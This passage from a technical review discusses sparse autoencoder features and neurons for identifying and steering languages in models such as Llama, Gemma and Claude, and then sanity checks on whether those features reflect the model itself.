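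On Llama 3.2 1B, the features did slightly worse than fastText and the neurons did poorly. The results on the Gemma models were mixed:

| Model | Features | Neurons | fastText |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 92.4% | 89.8% | 98.3% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 91.7% | 92.2% | 98.3% |

Most of the shortfall comes from English. The Gemma 2 9B features identified none of the English texts correctly, and the neurons identified 10%. On the other 14 languages, all three methods correctly identified about 98% of texts. In the smaller Gemma model, the figure was 98% for the features and fastText and 96% for the neurons. Excluding English inflates the scores of methods that almost never predict it, but the results still show that the features fail mainly on English.

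Fewer than half of the texts that the 9B features labelled Turkish were Turkish. Errors on languages other than English are too few to account for the rest, so well over 80% of the English texts must have been labelled Turkish. Andrylie and colleagues blame the counting rule, which favours languages with more features, because English has the fewest in both Gemma models. They add that JumpReLU autoencoders don't limit how many features are active at once, which can make the imbalance worse.

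The same bias appears in Llama. The classifier labeled a German sentence about the Russian chess player Olga Girya as Russian. The sentence gives her name in both Latin and Cyrillic letters, and a Russian feature in layer 10 was active on both versions. Russian also has twice as many features as German. Dividing each language's count by its number of features or neurons might fix some of these errors.

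### Is the comparison fair?

The selection rules differed: a feature had to belong to a single language, whereas a neuron could belong to several as long as its entropy was low. Shared neurons will spread damage to other languages and add to the wrong counts in language identification, and the tests found both faults. Some of the neurons' apparent polysemanticity may therefore come from the selection rule. A fairer baseline would use only neurons that pass the single-language rule.

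The features also came from a larger pool. Llama 3.2 1B has 8,192 neurons per MLP layer, or 131,072 in total, compared with about 2.1 million features. The most selective 1% of neurons is about 1,300 neurons, while one candidate feature in 3,900, or about 0.03%, passed the feature rule. The most selective 0.03% of neurons might isolate a language better than the most selective 1%. Researchers choose this percentage. *Language Arithmetics* (2025) tried 1% to 5%, and *Sparse Subnetwork Enhancement for Underrepresented Languages in Large Language Models* (2025) used 5%.

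Features and neurons were also measured at different points in the layer. The autoencoders take as input the MLP layer's output, after the second matrix has combined all the neurons, so a feature can draw on hundreds of them. Andrylie and colleagues measured the neurons one by one, before that step. This is a fair test of whether single neurons are enough, but as with the Arabic script feature, it leaves open whether a few neurons together would do as well. Gurnee and colleagues built classifiers that use small groups of neurons, but Andrylie and colleagues did not include one in their comparison.

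A neuron also counts as active whenever its activation is above zero, whereas a feature has to be among the 32 strongest for that token in the Llama autoencoders, or above its own learned threshold in the Gemma ones. Weak activity on the wrong language therefore counts against a neuron but not against a feature. Giving each neuron its own threshold would remove this disadvantage.

Suppression raises a more technical problem. Llama's MLP layers are gated, which means that a neuron's contribution is the product of two numbers:

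$$\text{contribution of neuron } i = h_i \, u_i \, \mathbf{d}_i$$

Here $h_i$ is the activation that LAPE measures, $u_i$ is a second number, possibly negative, computed from the same input, and $\mathbf{d}_i$ is the direction that the neuron writes. Andrylie and colleagues suppressed a neuron by subtracting a multiple of $\mathbf{d}_i$, regardless of $u_i$. If $u_i$ is usually negative on Hindi text, the neuron is already pushing the output along $-\mathbf{d}_i$, so the subtraction strengthens its effect. This might help explain why suppressing the Hindi neurons hardly affected Hindi. Tang and colleagues avoided the problem by setting $h_i$ to zero, which removes the whole product.

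These differences mostly favour the features. The results on Llama 3.2 1B are therefore decent evidence that autoencoder features isolate languages better than neurons chosen by the usual method, but much weaker evidence that they do so better than the best neurons. The near tie on Gemma 2 9B adds to the doubt about that second claim, although its autoencoders were trained mainly on English, which probably made the features worse.

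### Features that look like topics

Some of the 540 features have explanations that describe a topic instead of a language. A Thai feature in layer 5 has an explanation about the word "Thailand", a Portuguese feature has one about Brazil, and two Korean features have explanations about King Sejong, during whose reign the Korean alphabet was invented. If these were only topic features, the selection method would have failed.

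However, a pure topic feature could not have passed, because the rule requires activity in 98% of sentences and few sentences mention Thailand. The Thai feature was active in all 1,997 Thai examples from two of the datasets, and on 82% of Thai tokens, but its strongest activations are on the country's name in Italian, Portuguese, German and other languages. GPT-4.1 was given only the strongest examples, so its description covered the topic but not the language.

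The mistake is visible in the scores. Every sentence that the scoring model picked out using the "Thailand" explanation activated the feature, but the model found only 8% of the sentences that activated it. With the two King Sejong explanations, it found 4% and 6%. A high median score across all the features can hide such cases.

A feature that is weakly active on Thai and strongly active on "Thailand" in any language does not cleanly isolate Thai. It resembles the French neuron, which also fires on French names in other languages. Other features respond to things that have less in common. Turkish feature 97688 is most active on verb endings in Romance languages, and one Japanese feature is most active on parts of Bulgarian words. Autoencoder features can therefore be polysemantic too, at least across their full range of activity.

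### Language or script?

A unit can separate Thai from French by script alone, without representing either language. Verma, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Multilingual Language Models Encode Script Over Linguistic Structure*, tested whether both neurons and features depend on script in this way. They rewrote Hindi, Russian, Chinese and other texts in Latin letters and repeated the search for language-specific units. They measured the overlap between the original and new sets by dividing the number of units in both by the number in at least one.

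This overlap was typically below 0.3. For two sets of 100 units, an overlap of 0.3 means they share about 46. The units for romanised text did not match those for English either, so the model does not seem to treat Hindi in Latin letters as a kind of English. In Llama 3.2 1B, the overlap for neurons rose to about 0.3 in the middle layers, while the overlap for features stayed low in all layers. On this measure, features were no more consistent across scripts than neurons, and they were slightly less consistent in the middle layers.

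The larger models could translate romanised sentences reasonably well, so the low overlap does not come from an inability to read the text. The overlap may still exaggerate the difference, because the selection rules have sharp cut-offs. A feature whose activity falls from 98% of examples to 97% drops out of the set. Romanising all the non-Latin languages together also changes what each one is compared with, so a unit that responds to Hindi as before can drop out because other languages now activate it.

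Verma and colleagues also shuffled the words within sentences, which preserves the script and vocabulary but destroys the grammar. For languages with distinctive scripts, such as Thai, Korean and Chinese, the overlap often exceeded 0.7, so most of the units do not need normal word order. Several languages written in Latin letters had lower overlaps for features, but not for neurons. This may be because features for languages that share an alphabet depend partly on how words combine.

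## How do these features affect which language a model writes?

The language features described so far respond to text that a model reads. When the model writes, something must also determine the language of the next word, separately from its meaning. Experiments since 2024 suggest that many features represent meanings and respond to them in several languages, while a much smaller set marks the language of the output.

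### Features that several languages share

In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained sparse autoencoders with up to 34 million features on Anthropic's commercial model Claude 3 Sonnet. They used the residual stream halfway through the model, where they expected to find abstract features. Many of the features respond to one concept in several languages. For example, Anthropic reports that a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge is active on English mentions of the bridge and on discussions of it in Japanese, Chinese and Greek. These languages use different scripts, so shared tokens cannot explain the overlap. The feature also responds to pictures of the bridge, although the autoencoder was trained only on text.

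Brinkmann and colleagues (2025) found that models also represent some grammatical concepts with the same feature directions in very different languages (cited in Harrasse, Draye and colleagues, 2025, *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders*).

Harrasse and colleagues trained small models, with 12 layers and about 178 million parameters, and looked for shared features of all kinds in them. The training text was in English, German, French, Arabic and Chinese, and the share of English ranged from 20% to 90%. They extracted the features with cross-layer transcoders. Each transcoder feature reads the residual stream before one MLP layer and can contribute to the output of that layer and every later one, which makes it easier to follow a computation through the model.

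The entropy of each feature's activity across the five languages, calculated much as Tang and colleagues did for neurons, was fairly low in the early layers, high in the middle and lower again near the output. The middle layers therefore rely mostly on shared features, and the layers at either end rely more on features for one language. Models with only four layers did not have this pattern. A model trained without any English did, so the sharing in the middle layers does not depend on English.

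Near the output, a few features were active on 50 to 100% of the tokens in their own language. Such features can mark the language but carry little information about the content, because they are active on almost any topic. The dominant language in the training text had fewer such features than the other languages. Harrasse and colleagues suggest that English acts as a default, which needs less of an explicit signal.

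### One answer in three languages

Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) follows both kinds of feature through a single task. The researchers had Claude 3.5 Haiku complete a sentence with the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese, and used transcoder features to trace how the model arrived at each answer.

The three paths had the same structure. Features for smallness and for opposites became active in every language and together activated features for largeness. Other features tracked the language, for example by responding to an opening quotation mark in French text. The largeness and language features then jointly raised the score of the correct word in that language.

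The researchers tested this account by replacing one group of features at a time:

| Features removed | Features added | What the model wrote |
|---|---|---|
| Opposites | Synonyms | A synonym of "small", in the prompt's language |
| Smallness | Heat | The opposite of "hot", in the prompt's language |
| The prompt's language | Another language | The opposite of "small", in the other language |

The features for synonyms and heat came from English prompts but also worked in French and Chinese. This is good evidence that the model uses the same features for these ideas in all three languages. But the synonym features had to be six times as strong as they were in the English prompt, so the model probably represents the request for an opposite partly in ways that the researchers did not identify.

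The overlap between the languages was also incomplete. Of the 27 features in the shared parts of the path, 20 were active on all three prompts, and only 10 had enough influence to appear in the simplified diagram for each prompt. Anthropic acknowledges that the method captures only a fraction of the computation, even on short prompts. For example, it misses how features change what the attention layers attend to, which is how the "opposite" features seem to have much of their effect.

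To check how general the sharing is, the researchers translated paragraphs on many topics into French and Chinese. For each pair of versions, they divided the number of features active on both by the number active on either. They compared this overlap with that of unrelated paragraphs in the same languages. The overlap was again highest in the middle layers. The proportion of shared features in Haiku was more than twice that in a smaller model, and the increase was especially large for pairs of languages with different scripts, such as English and Chinese.

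Haiku's shared features for largeness acted more directly on the English words "large" and "big" than on their equivalents in other languages, which depended more on extra features for saying the word in that language. A model can therefore share representations of meaning across languages and still produce English more readily than other languages.

### The layers where language and content are settled

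Qian and Scherrer investigated when a model commits to a language and when it commits to the content. As part of this experiment, they switched Gemma 3 4B to English, an effect that small sets of autoencoder features could not reproduce.

They picked passages that exist in many languages and that the model translates well in one direction but badly in another. For instance, it might translate a passage into English well from Hindi but badly from Kashmiri. They ran both prompts and copied one residual stream vector, at a single layer, from the good run into the bad one. The vector came from the last token of the prompt, a colon after the name of the target language. They made the change only before the first generated token, then let the model write the whole translation. They repeated this at 18 layers for 22 pairs of translation directions.

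If both prompts in a pair asked for English, the copied vector could not change the output language, so any improvement had to come from the content. The experiment tested the vector's effect on the output language when both prompts started from the same text but asked for different languages.

Qian and Scherrer also varied the source of the vector. They took it from the same passage, from a different passage or from an average over many passages. In a fourth version, they added the difference between the averages for the good and bad runs. A vector from a different passage can supply the target language but not the right content, so the gap between its results and those of the same-passage vector measures how much content the vector carries.

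In Gemma 3 4B, copying vectors before layer 15 had almost no effect. Later layers can read the rest of the prompt again through attention, which would undo a change made too early. Between layers 15 and 16, vectors from prompts with English as the target began to switch the output to English, and the match with an English reference translation rose from about 8 to 28.5 on a scale from 0 to 100. At layer 16, using vectors from the wrong passage instead of the same one changed the score by only 0.02 points, so their content made no difference.

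At layer 17, it mattered which passage the vector came from. When the target language was the same in both prompts, copying a vector from the same passage scored 4.4 points higher than copying one from the wrong passage, compared with 0.4 points at layer 16. The difference was clearer on a reading-comprehension test with four possible answers. Copying the vector from a language in which the model answered a question correctly gave 22% accuracy at layer 16 and 71% at layer 17. Copying vectors from other questions gave about 26%, close to chance.

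Switches to languages other than English usually took effect much later, at layers 22 to 24, and succeeded less often. The copied vector switched the output from Khmer to Chinese in up to 44% of cases, but from Norwegian Nynorsk to Swedish in only 12% and from Ukrainian to Russian in 8%.

The order was the same in all three models that Qian and Scherrer tested:

| | Gemma 3 4B | Qwen3.5 9B | Llama 3.1 8B |
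|---|---|---|---|
| Number of layers | 34 | 32 | 32 |
| Switch to English begins to work | 16 | 18 | 13 |
| Content begins to transfer | 17 | 19 | 14 |
| Choice between close relatives | 24 | 28 | 24 |

In Llama, the switch to English built up gradually over layers 10 to 13, so the boundary between the first two stages is less sharp there.

Qian and Scherrer interpret the first stage as an English default that later layers override. The copying experiment alone does not prove this, since it shows only that an English target can take effect at that depth. Better evidence comes from converting each layer's residual stream directly into next-token scores, which shows that English led temporarily even when the prompt asked for another language. When Gemma was translating from English into Nynorsk, the probability of common English function words rose from about 1% at layer 16 to 47% at layer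 22, then fell to 3% by layer 33. When the target was Russian, Cyrillic characters had 5 to 10% of the probability up to layer 23, 38% at layer 24 and 97% at layer 33.

The layer numbers show only where the vector at one position in the prompt can change the output. The model may have determined the language earlier, at another token. This may be why changing features in the first few layers could change Haiku's output language, while copying a vector did not change Gemma's until layer 15.

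### What the autoencoder adds to this account

Qian and Scherrer used autoencoder features to examine the same vectors. They calculated how much of the direction towards English the 50 most relevant features could reproduce when combined, as a share of the direction's squared length. The share was 80% at layer 13, 48% at layer 15, 54% at layer 16 and 76% at layer 17. Fifty random directions would cover about 2% of the stream's 2,560 dimensions, so the features capture much of the direction at all four layers. They capture the least in the layers where the switch begins to work. Using 100 features raised the share at layer 15 only to 54%.

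With closely related languages, by contrast, changing the features did not switch the language. This was true even though the top 50 features at layers 24 and 25 reproduced 91 to 95% of the direction separating Nynorsk from Swedish or Ukrainian from Russian. The failure is only limited evidence against the features' influence, because even copying the entire vector at that layer produced the desired language in only 6 to 7% of cases, compared with 0 to 3% without any change. The features may accurately indicate the model's output language, while the computation that determines it happens mainly at other tokens.

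The autoencoder did better in a different test. The researchers divided the features in each copied vector into those active for at least 90% of the passages and those specific to fewer passages. At layer 16, removing the passage-specific features kept the switch to English and improved the translation score by 4.6 points. Removing them lowered the score by 3.6 points at layer 17 and by 18.5 points at layer 28. Removing a random selection of features with the same total strength was much worse at every layer. The passage-specific features therefore begin to matter at the layer where content begins to transfer, which supports the division between features for meaning and more general signals.

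This analysis worked only in Gemma. The autoencoders for Qwen and Llama reconstructed the vectors too poorly for the researchers to separate the two groups.

### Steering with features from one language

If a few features mark the output language, strengthening them should control it. Earlier methods compared texts in several languages to find such features. The random-token filter that Wong and colleagues used to find Llama's language features needs text in only one. It is the core of their steering method, LangFIR (Language Feature Identification via Random-token Filtering), which has four steps:

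1. Run about 100 sentences in the target language, and a random-token sequence of similar length for each, through the model and the autoencoder for one layer. Average each feature's strength over the tokens of each sequence.
2. Keep the features that are active in at least a set share of the sentences, between 80% and 100%. Discard any that are active in at least that share of the random sequences.
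3. Rank the remaining features by their average strength on the target language and select the top *k*.
4. Combine the selected features into a steering vector and add it to the residual stream each time the model generates a token.

The vector is

$$\mathbf{v} = \sum_{j} \bar{f}_j\,\mathbf{d}_j$$

where $\bar{f}_j$ is the average strength of feature *j* on the target language and $\mathbf{d}_j$ is its decoder direction. The researchers scale **v** to length 1 and multiply it by a strength α that they choose on a small set of test sentences.

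The filter matters most. When Wong and colleagues left it out on Llama 3.1 8B, the share of outputs in the right language fell about 18-fold, even after they retuned the other settings. Most features that are active in every French sentence have nothing to do with French, and without the filter they dominate the vector.

The filter may also help explain why LangFIR finds so little for English. If many tokens in the vocabulary are English words or parts of them, nearly every random sequence will contain some. A genuine English feature could then be active in all the sequences, and LangFIR would discard it. Wong and colleagues instead attribute the result to the entanglement of English with general concepts, and both explanations could be true.

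They tested LangFIR by asking three models to translate English sentences into an unnamed target language, with only the steering vector to indicate which one. The twelve target languages included Spanish, Polish, Vietnamese and Chinese, and the sentences came from three datasets. The score is again the share of outputs in the right language multiplied by the BLEU score of those outputs:

| Method | Gemma 3 1B | Gemma 3 4B | Llama 3.1 8B |
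|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 0.8 | 2.6 | 1.5 |
| Best other method using text in one language | 3.3 | 10.5 | 6.6 |
| Difference between average activities | 15.3 | 23.9 | 22.2 |
| LangFIR | 15.5 | 26.6 | 23.4 |
| Naming the language in the prompt | 22.2 | 35.5 | 34.7 |

LangFIR clearly beats the other methods that use text in one language. Its lead over the plain difference vector, which needs text in two languages, is small except on Gemma 3 4B. LangFIR needs very few features. On two of the three datasets, the best setting for Llama used a single feature per language. Llama's scores changed little when the researchers used 10 sentences instead of 100.

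LangFIR did much worse in some languages than its averages suggest. On Llama, it scored 4.5 for Vietnamese and 2.7 for Dutch, while the plain difference vector scored 19.7 and 23.7. Across the other ten languages, LangFIR averaged 27.3 and the difference vector 22.3. On Gemma 3 4B, LangFIR scored 1.3 for Polish and 0.3 for Czech on one dataset. Wong and colleagues suggest that the autoencoders may represent some languages poorly, and that settings chosen using only Chinese, Spanish, French and German may not suit the rest.

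Naming the language in the prompt worked better than any steering method on translation. It did worse on a second task, in which the models read an English passage and had to answer a question about it in another language. LangFIR averaged 19.4 on word overlap with the correct answers, the difference vector 18.9 and the prompt 10.8. With neither steering nor the prompt, the models scored 13.2, perhaps because an English answer can contain the right name or number, and several other steering methods did no better. With the prompt alone, the models nearly always answered in English. But these were base models, which haven't been trained to follow instructions, so a chatbot might well follow the same prompt.

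### Does multilingual training improve the features?

Researchers usually train autoencoders for large models mostly on English text. Al Ghussin, Gurgurov and colleagues (2026), in *Multilingual Steering by Design*, argue that this weakens or eliminates features for other languages. To test the effect on steering, they trained two sets of autoencoders for Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B, one on Wikipedia text in 21 languages and the other on English Wikipedia alone. Both sets had the same design and amount of training.

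The researchers prompted each model to translate an English sentence, with the instruction written in one language, and steered the output towards another. A German instruction would normally produce a German translation, so the steering had to override the prompt. The results below are averages over all combinations of 20 languages, at the layers the researchers expected to work best. Quality is the score out of 100 from COMET, an automatic measure of translation quality.

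| Model and layer | Right language, multilingual | Right language, English-only | Quality, multilingual | Quality, English-only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B, layer 14 | 54.4% | 52.2% | 73.6 | 73.2 |
| Gemma 2 9B, layer 23 | 24.3% | 21.7% | 58.2 | 55.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, layer 13 | 58.2% | 62.1% | 66.3 | 60.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, layer 15 | 57.0% | 60.9% | 73.3 | 71.6 |

Training the autoencoders on multilingual data improved translation quality in all four cases, though by only 0.4 points at Gemma's best layer. Llama, however, wrote in the right language more often with the English-only autoencoders. For summaries, multilingual training raised the share in the right language from 59% to 66% at layer 13 of Llama but lowered it from 44% to 30% at layer 15. These results do not support the claim that multilingual autoencoders are consistently better at both controlling the language and preserving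 quality.

The English-only autoencoders from Al Ghussin and colleagues show that training only on English does not remove the information needed for steering. The public autoencoders for Llama failed almost completely in the same test, with the right language in at most 2.4% of translations at any layer. Al Ghussin and colleagues partly blame English-heavy training data, but their own English-only autoencoders succeeded, so the main cause must be something else. Poor reconstruction is a likely candidate, given the errors that Qian and Scherrer measured in autoencoders from the same collection. The results were closer on Gemma, where the English-only set gave better quality than the public one at layers 14 and 23. It produced the right language more often at layer 14, 52% against 45%, but slightly less often at layer 23, 22% against 25%.

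The test is less suited to detecting blurred features. The researchers took the average feature strengths on the target language and subtracted the averages on the other languages, which gave a vector **w** with one number per feature. They added α**w** to the feature strengths, decoded the result and restored the autoencoder's original error. Because the decoder is linear, this amounts to

$$\mathbf{x}' = \mathbf{x} + \alpha W_d\,\mathbf{w}$$

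and $W_d\,\mathbf{w}$ is the average reconstruction for the target language minus the average for the others. If the reconstructions were perfect, it would be exactly the ordinary difference vector, whatever features the autoencoder had learned. An English-only autoencoder could spread French over hundreds of vague features and still steer well. The experiment therefore shows that English-only training preserves most of the difference between languages, but leaves open whether individual features become less clear. LangFIR is a better test of individual features, and it found selective ones in public autoencoders. Its failures on Vietnamese and Dutch may be cases where the features really are missing or blurred.

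Each autoencoder in both sets also trained on only about 123 million of the 2.1 billion tokens selected for its set, or roughly 6 million per language in the multilingual case. Longer training could widen or close the gap.

Al Ghussin and colleagues also proposed a rule for choosing the steering layer in advance. They calculated how much of the variation among all the languages' difference vectors lay along a single direction. They called this share "multilinguality" and the remainder "separability", and recommended layers where the two are equal. However, each vector measures how one language differs from the rest, so the vectors cannot all point the same way. A high share means that one contrast, perhaps between two groups of languages, accounts for most of the differences, so "multilinguality" does not directly measure what the languages have in common.

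The rule picked useful layers in Llama, but in Gemma it picked both layer 14 and layer 23, and steering at layer 23 produced the right language less than half as often as steering at layer 14. The researchers tested only five layers per model, so there may be better layers between them.

The choice of layer matters. At layer 6 of Llama, English-only autoencoders put 69% of the outputs in the right language, but the text hardly resembled the reference translation. At layer 25, both sets succeeded less than 1% of the time. This fits Qian and Scherrer's finding that Llama's final language is set at around layer 24. But the researchers used the same steering strength at every layer, and the residual stream usually has larger values in deeper layers, so steering may also have had less effect there.

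### Does the model use these directions itself?

Successful steering shows that a direction can push a model towards a language, but not that the direction normally determines which language the model writes. For example, a direction near the output could produce French simply by raising the scores of French tokens, even if no later layer used it as a language signal. Researchers also tune the steering strength to get the best results, and that strength may be well outside the range that occurs naturally.

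Removing a feature tests whether the model depends on it at its normal strength. In Llama, LangFIR's features for languages other than English did well on this test. Together with the steering results, this is decent evidence that the model uses these directions. But the removal tests measured how well the model predicted existing text, not whether a model about to write in Portuguese would switch to another language without the feature.

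The steering results of Wong and colleagues seem to conflict with those of Qian and Scherrer, who could not switch Gemma 3 4B to English with a few features, but differences between the experiments could explain this. Wong and colleagues steered towards languages other than English at every generated token. They chose a strength for the task and used a prompt that did not specify a language. Qian and Scherrer intervened once, before the first token, and had to override a language named in the prompt. They used the features at their natural strength or four times that, and their target was English, for which language features are hardest to find.

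Harrasse and colleagues ran a test that stays closer to the model's normal activity. They turned off the late-layer features for the prompt's language and turned on those for another language, at the strengths they had when the model processed a translation of the prompt. The right word in the new language rose sharply in the model's ranking. But the researchers usually had to change more features or adjust the strengths to make it the top prediction. These features therefore seem to carry only part of the signal that determines the output language.

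## Do the features belong to the model or to the autoencoder?

Base64 and Arabic script look so unlike ordinary English that a simple program can pick them out. An autoencoder might find them for the same reason, whether or not the language model uses them. Bricken and colleagues acknowledge that a model's activity mixes patterns from the text with what the model computes from them, and that correlations in the text can persist as far as the neuron outputs.

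Even if the model's activity contains real structure, the autoencoder might divide it up in a way that depends on its own size, sparsity rule and starting weights. A researcher who trained it again would then get a different list of features.

### A model with shuffled weights

The main reply to the first worry is that the autoencoder trains without any information about how the model uses the neuron outputs, yet the features' effects on predictions match the text that activates them. As a control, Bricken and colleagues also shuffled the entries within each weight matrix of their transformer, which kept the weights' values but destroyed their arrangement, and trained an autoencoder on the shuffled model's activity. Many of its features fired on a single token, such as "span", "file" or the full stop. Others fired on seemingly arbitrary parts of code or of LaTeX, a typesetting language, and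 the researchers found no sensible interpretation for them. They concluded that training gives a model's activity a richer structure than the text alone would.

This control is more convincing for base64 than for Arabic. A feature that fired only on the byte D8, the first token of many Arabic letters, would detect Arabic script quite accurately, even in a model that had learned nothing. But a base64 detector has to fire on many different tokens, most of which also occur in other text.

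### Scores that random models can match

The evidence is less clear for larger models. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained autoencoders on the residual streams of Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They compared the trained models with several random versions. In some, they replaced the weights with random numbers of the same mean and variance. Another was the model before training.

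For each autoencoder, a language model wrote explanations of 100 features. It was then given passages with certain tokens marked and used the explanation to judge whether the feature was active on those tokens. In many settings, the scores were similar for trained and random models, and for Pythia 6.9B the curves overlapped. Measures of reconstruction were often similar too. Scores fell to nearly chance only in a control where every occurrence of a token, such as "the", got a new random vector.

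The gap between trained and random models was wider for the smallest Pythia models. This fits the 2023 study, in which automated scores distinguished a trained one-layer model from a random one.

A random network still gives the same token a similar vector each time, so an autoencoder can learn a feature for that token, and such a feature is easy to explain. Heap and colleagues measured how widely each feature's activity was spread over different tokens. The spread grew with depth in trained models, while the features in random models stayed tied to one or a few tokens. Trained models therefore had different kinds of features from random ones, but the usual scores did not reflect this difference.

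These results weaken any argument that a feature must belong to the model because it has a good explanation. For instance, the median accuracy of about 75% for explanations of language features in Llama 3.2 1B is not by itself evidence that Llama learned those features. The results cast much less doubt on the ablation results. Removing French features from a trained model does clear and mostly selective damage, whereas a random model predicts French so badly that removing a feature could hardly make it worse.

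The code-switching test of Deng and colleagues gives some evidence that the features belong to the model. A Spanish feature that turns on at a Korean noun must depend on the earlier words. But even untrained attention layers blend in information from earlier tokens, so a model with random weights might show some of the same effect. Running the test on such a model would check this.

### Autoencoders with random parts

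Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, randomised parts of the autoencoder instead of the language model. In one version, they fixed the decoder directions at random values. In another, the directions could move during training but had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their random starting points. In a third, they fixed the encoder weights, so chance largely determined which texts could activate each feature.

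These autoencoders were trained on activations from the middle of Gemma 2 2B and have 73,728 features each. The probing test in the table measures how well the single best feature can identify a property of a text, where guessing would score 50%. The score is an average over several kinds of task, including language identification. In the editing test, the goal is to change one fact about an entity while preserving others.

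| Autoencoder | Variance explained | Probing accuracy | Editing score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 85% | 72% | 0.72 |
| Decoder kept near random start | 79% | 66% | 0.73 |
| Random decoder | 57% | 69% | 0.55 |
| Random encoder | 48% | 64% | 0.64 |

Fully trained autoencoders explained significantly more variance than Korznikov and colleagues' baselines in all 30 comparisons across models and layers. They were also significantly better at probing in 21 and at editing in 20, so the paper slightly overstates its result when it says the baselines "match" them. But the gaps are small given how severely the baselines were restricted. An autoencoder has tens of thousands of features, so one of them may track a language fairly well by chance.

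The handicaps are also less severe than they sound. The first two versions still train the encoder, which determines when each feature is active. A direction with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to its starting point can also have a similarity of 0.6 to another direction that the training favours, far more than chance would give in 2,304 dimensions. In the version with a random encoder, which is the harshest test of readable features, only about 30% of features had explanation scores above 0.7.

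A test on artificial data gives stronger evidence. The researchers built vectors of 100 numbers from 3,200 known directions, with about 20 active at a time, and gave the autoencoders the right number of features. When some directions were much more common than others, all four autoencoder designs explained 71% of the variance, but TopK recovered only 43% of the true directions and the other three recovered 7 to 9%. Almost all the recovered directions were among the most common. An autoencoder can therefore reconstruct its data well with mostly wrong features, at least when the true ones are numerous and rare.

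Korznikov and colleagues present this as a critique of how researchers evaluate autoencoders, not of autoencoders themselves. For languages, it means a classifier built from features is weak evidence that the features belong to the model, and ablation experiments would be stronger with a frozen autoencoder as a baseline. The editing test by Korznikov and colleagues doesn't provide this comparison, because it involves learning which features to change together instead of removing one.

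### Do different models have the same features?

Universality is the hypothesis that different models learn the same features. If it holds, the features are unlikely to be accidents of one training run. Bricken and colleagues caution that the method itself could produce the same artefact every time.

The median best-match correlation between two transformers was 0.72 for features and 0.46 for neurons. Squaring these values shows that a typical feature shares about 52% of its variance with its match and a typical neuron about 21%, a wider gap than the one between the correlations. The comparison favours features somewhat, because each feature had several thousand possible matches and each neuron had only 512.

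There are looser parallels with other work. The researchers compare a French feature in the 512-feature run, A/0/14, with the findings of Gurnee and colleagues. A German feature in the same run, A/0/493, resembles one that another researcher had found in a residual stream.

Later studies compared models that differ in more than their starting weights. Lan, Torr and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders*, paired features by how closely their activations matched on the same text, for example between Gemma 2 2B and Gemma 2 9B. They then tested whether the paired features were arranged alike, so that two features close together in one model had partners close together in the other. They compared arrangements because each model has its own coordinates, which rules out comparing the directions themselves. The arrangements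 were much more similar than for random pairings, especially in the middle layers.

However, Lan and colleagues kept only feature pairs that shared a keyword among their most activating tokens, and dropped those that responded mainly to punctuation, spaces and similar tokens. This filtering raised the scores considerably. The result therefore describes the features that two models visibly share, but does not show how much of each model those features make up.

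*One Adapter Pair per Model* (2026) uses one autoencoder for several models. The autoencoder learned its 32,768 features from Llama, Qwen3, SmolLM2 and Falcon3 together, after each model's activity was translated into a common space. It left 13 to 15% of the variance unexplained for these four models and, without retraining, 11% for a fifth, OLMo. This is good evidence that the models share structure, but the translation may create some of the similarity, and a low reconstruction error doesn't prove that each feature means the same thing in every model.

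### Do two runs on one model agree?

Two autoencoders trained on the same model often learn different features, which makes agreement between models less impressive. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) compared runs that differed only in their random starting weights. They paired the features of two runs and counted a pair as shared if both its encoder and its decoder directions had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. In an autoencoder with about 131,000 features for an MLP layer of Llama 3 8B, only 30% were shared. In a smaller autoencoder for Pythia 160M, 42% were shared, and even across nine runs, about 35% of a run's features appeared in no other run. Some of these unmatched features had good explanations, so a single run probably misses features worth finding.

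How well features match between training runs depends heavily on the autoencoder's design. Autoencoders with a ReLU and an L1 penalty, the type behind the 2023 features, agreed more from run to run than TopK ones. Smaller dictionaries and longer training also increased agreement. The low figures for Llama are therefore a poor guide to the 4,096-feature run with the Arabic and base64 features, though they are more relevant to the later large TopK dictionaries.

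Different training runs can also produce different individual features but similar subspaces. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 autoencoders on one layer of GPT-2. On average, a feature reappeared in about 75% of the other runs, but few features were close to that average. Many reappeared in almost every run, and a smaller group reappeared in almost none.

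Removing the features that recurred across runs damaged both the reconstruction and the model's predictions far more than removing four times as many unstable ones. The unstable features more often responded to fragments of words, capital letters or punctuation. Although they did not recur individually, together they covered much the same region of activation space in every run, much as different pairs of axes can span the same sheet of paper.

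Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, seem to contradict this. They ranked features by how much damage removing them did. In GPT-2, an average of 47 of the top 50 had no match in a second run, compared with about 27 of 50 features chosen at random.

The cause is that a few coordinates of the activity take enormous values at certain tokens, so in the middle layers of the models tested, 70 to 99.9% of the variance lies along one direction, **v**. An autoencoder can reconstruct **v** with a single feature or with two, such as 0.6**v** + 0.8**u** and 0.6**v** − 0.8**u**, each at a strength of 0.83, because the **u** parts cancel. Removing either of the two leaves a large **u** component, which makes the removed feature look very important. The choice of **u** is arbitrary, so the next run produces a different one.

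An L1 penalty discourages using the pair, because its total strength is 1.67 and the single feature's is only 1. TopK limits the number of active features but ignores their strengths, so when the limit leaves room for an extra feature, it favors neither solution. When Delisle and Tan added a strength penalty to their TopK autoencoders for GPT-2, agreement among the top 50 rose from 6% to 95%. The features responsible for the low agreement make up only about 1% of each dictionary, which is why Gerasimov and colleagues could find that stable features matter more overall.

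Researchers usually choose language features by how selectively they respond, so this fault affects those features less directly. It is a bigger problem for anyone who looks for a model's key features by ranking them by how much damage ablating them causes. The figures also cover whole dictionaries, so the rate for language features could be higher or lower.

### Is there a correct list?

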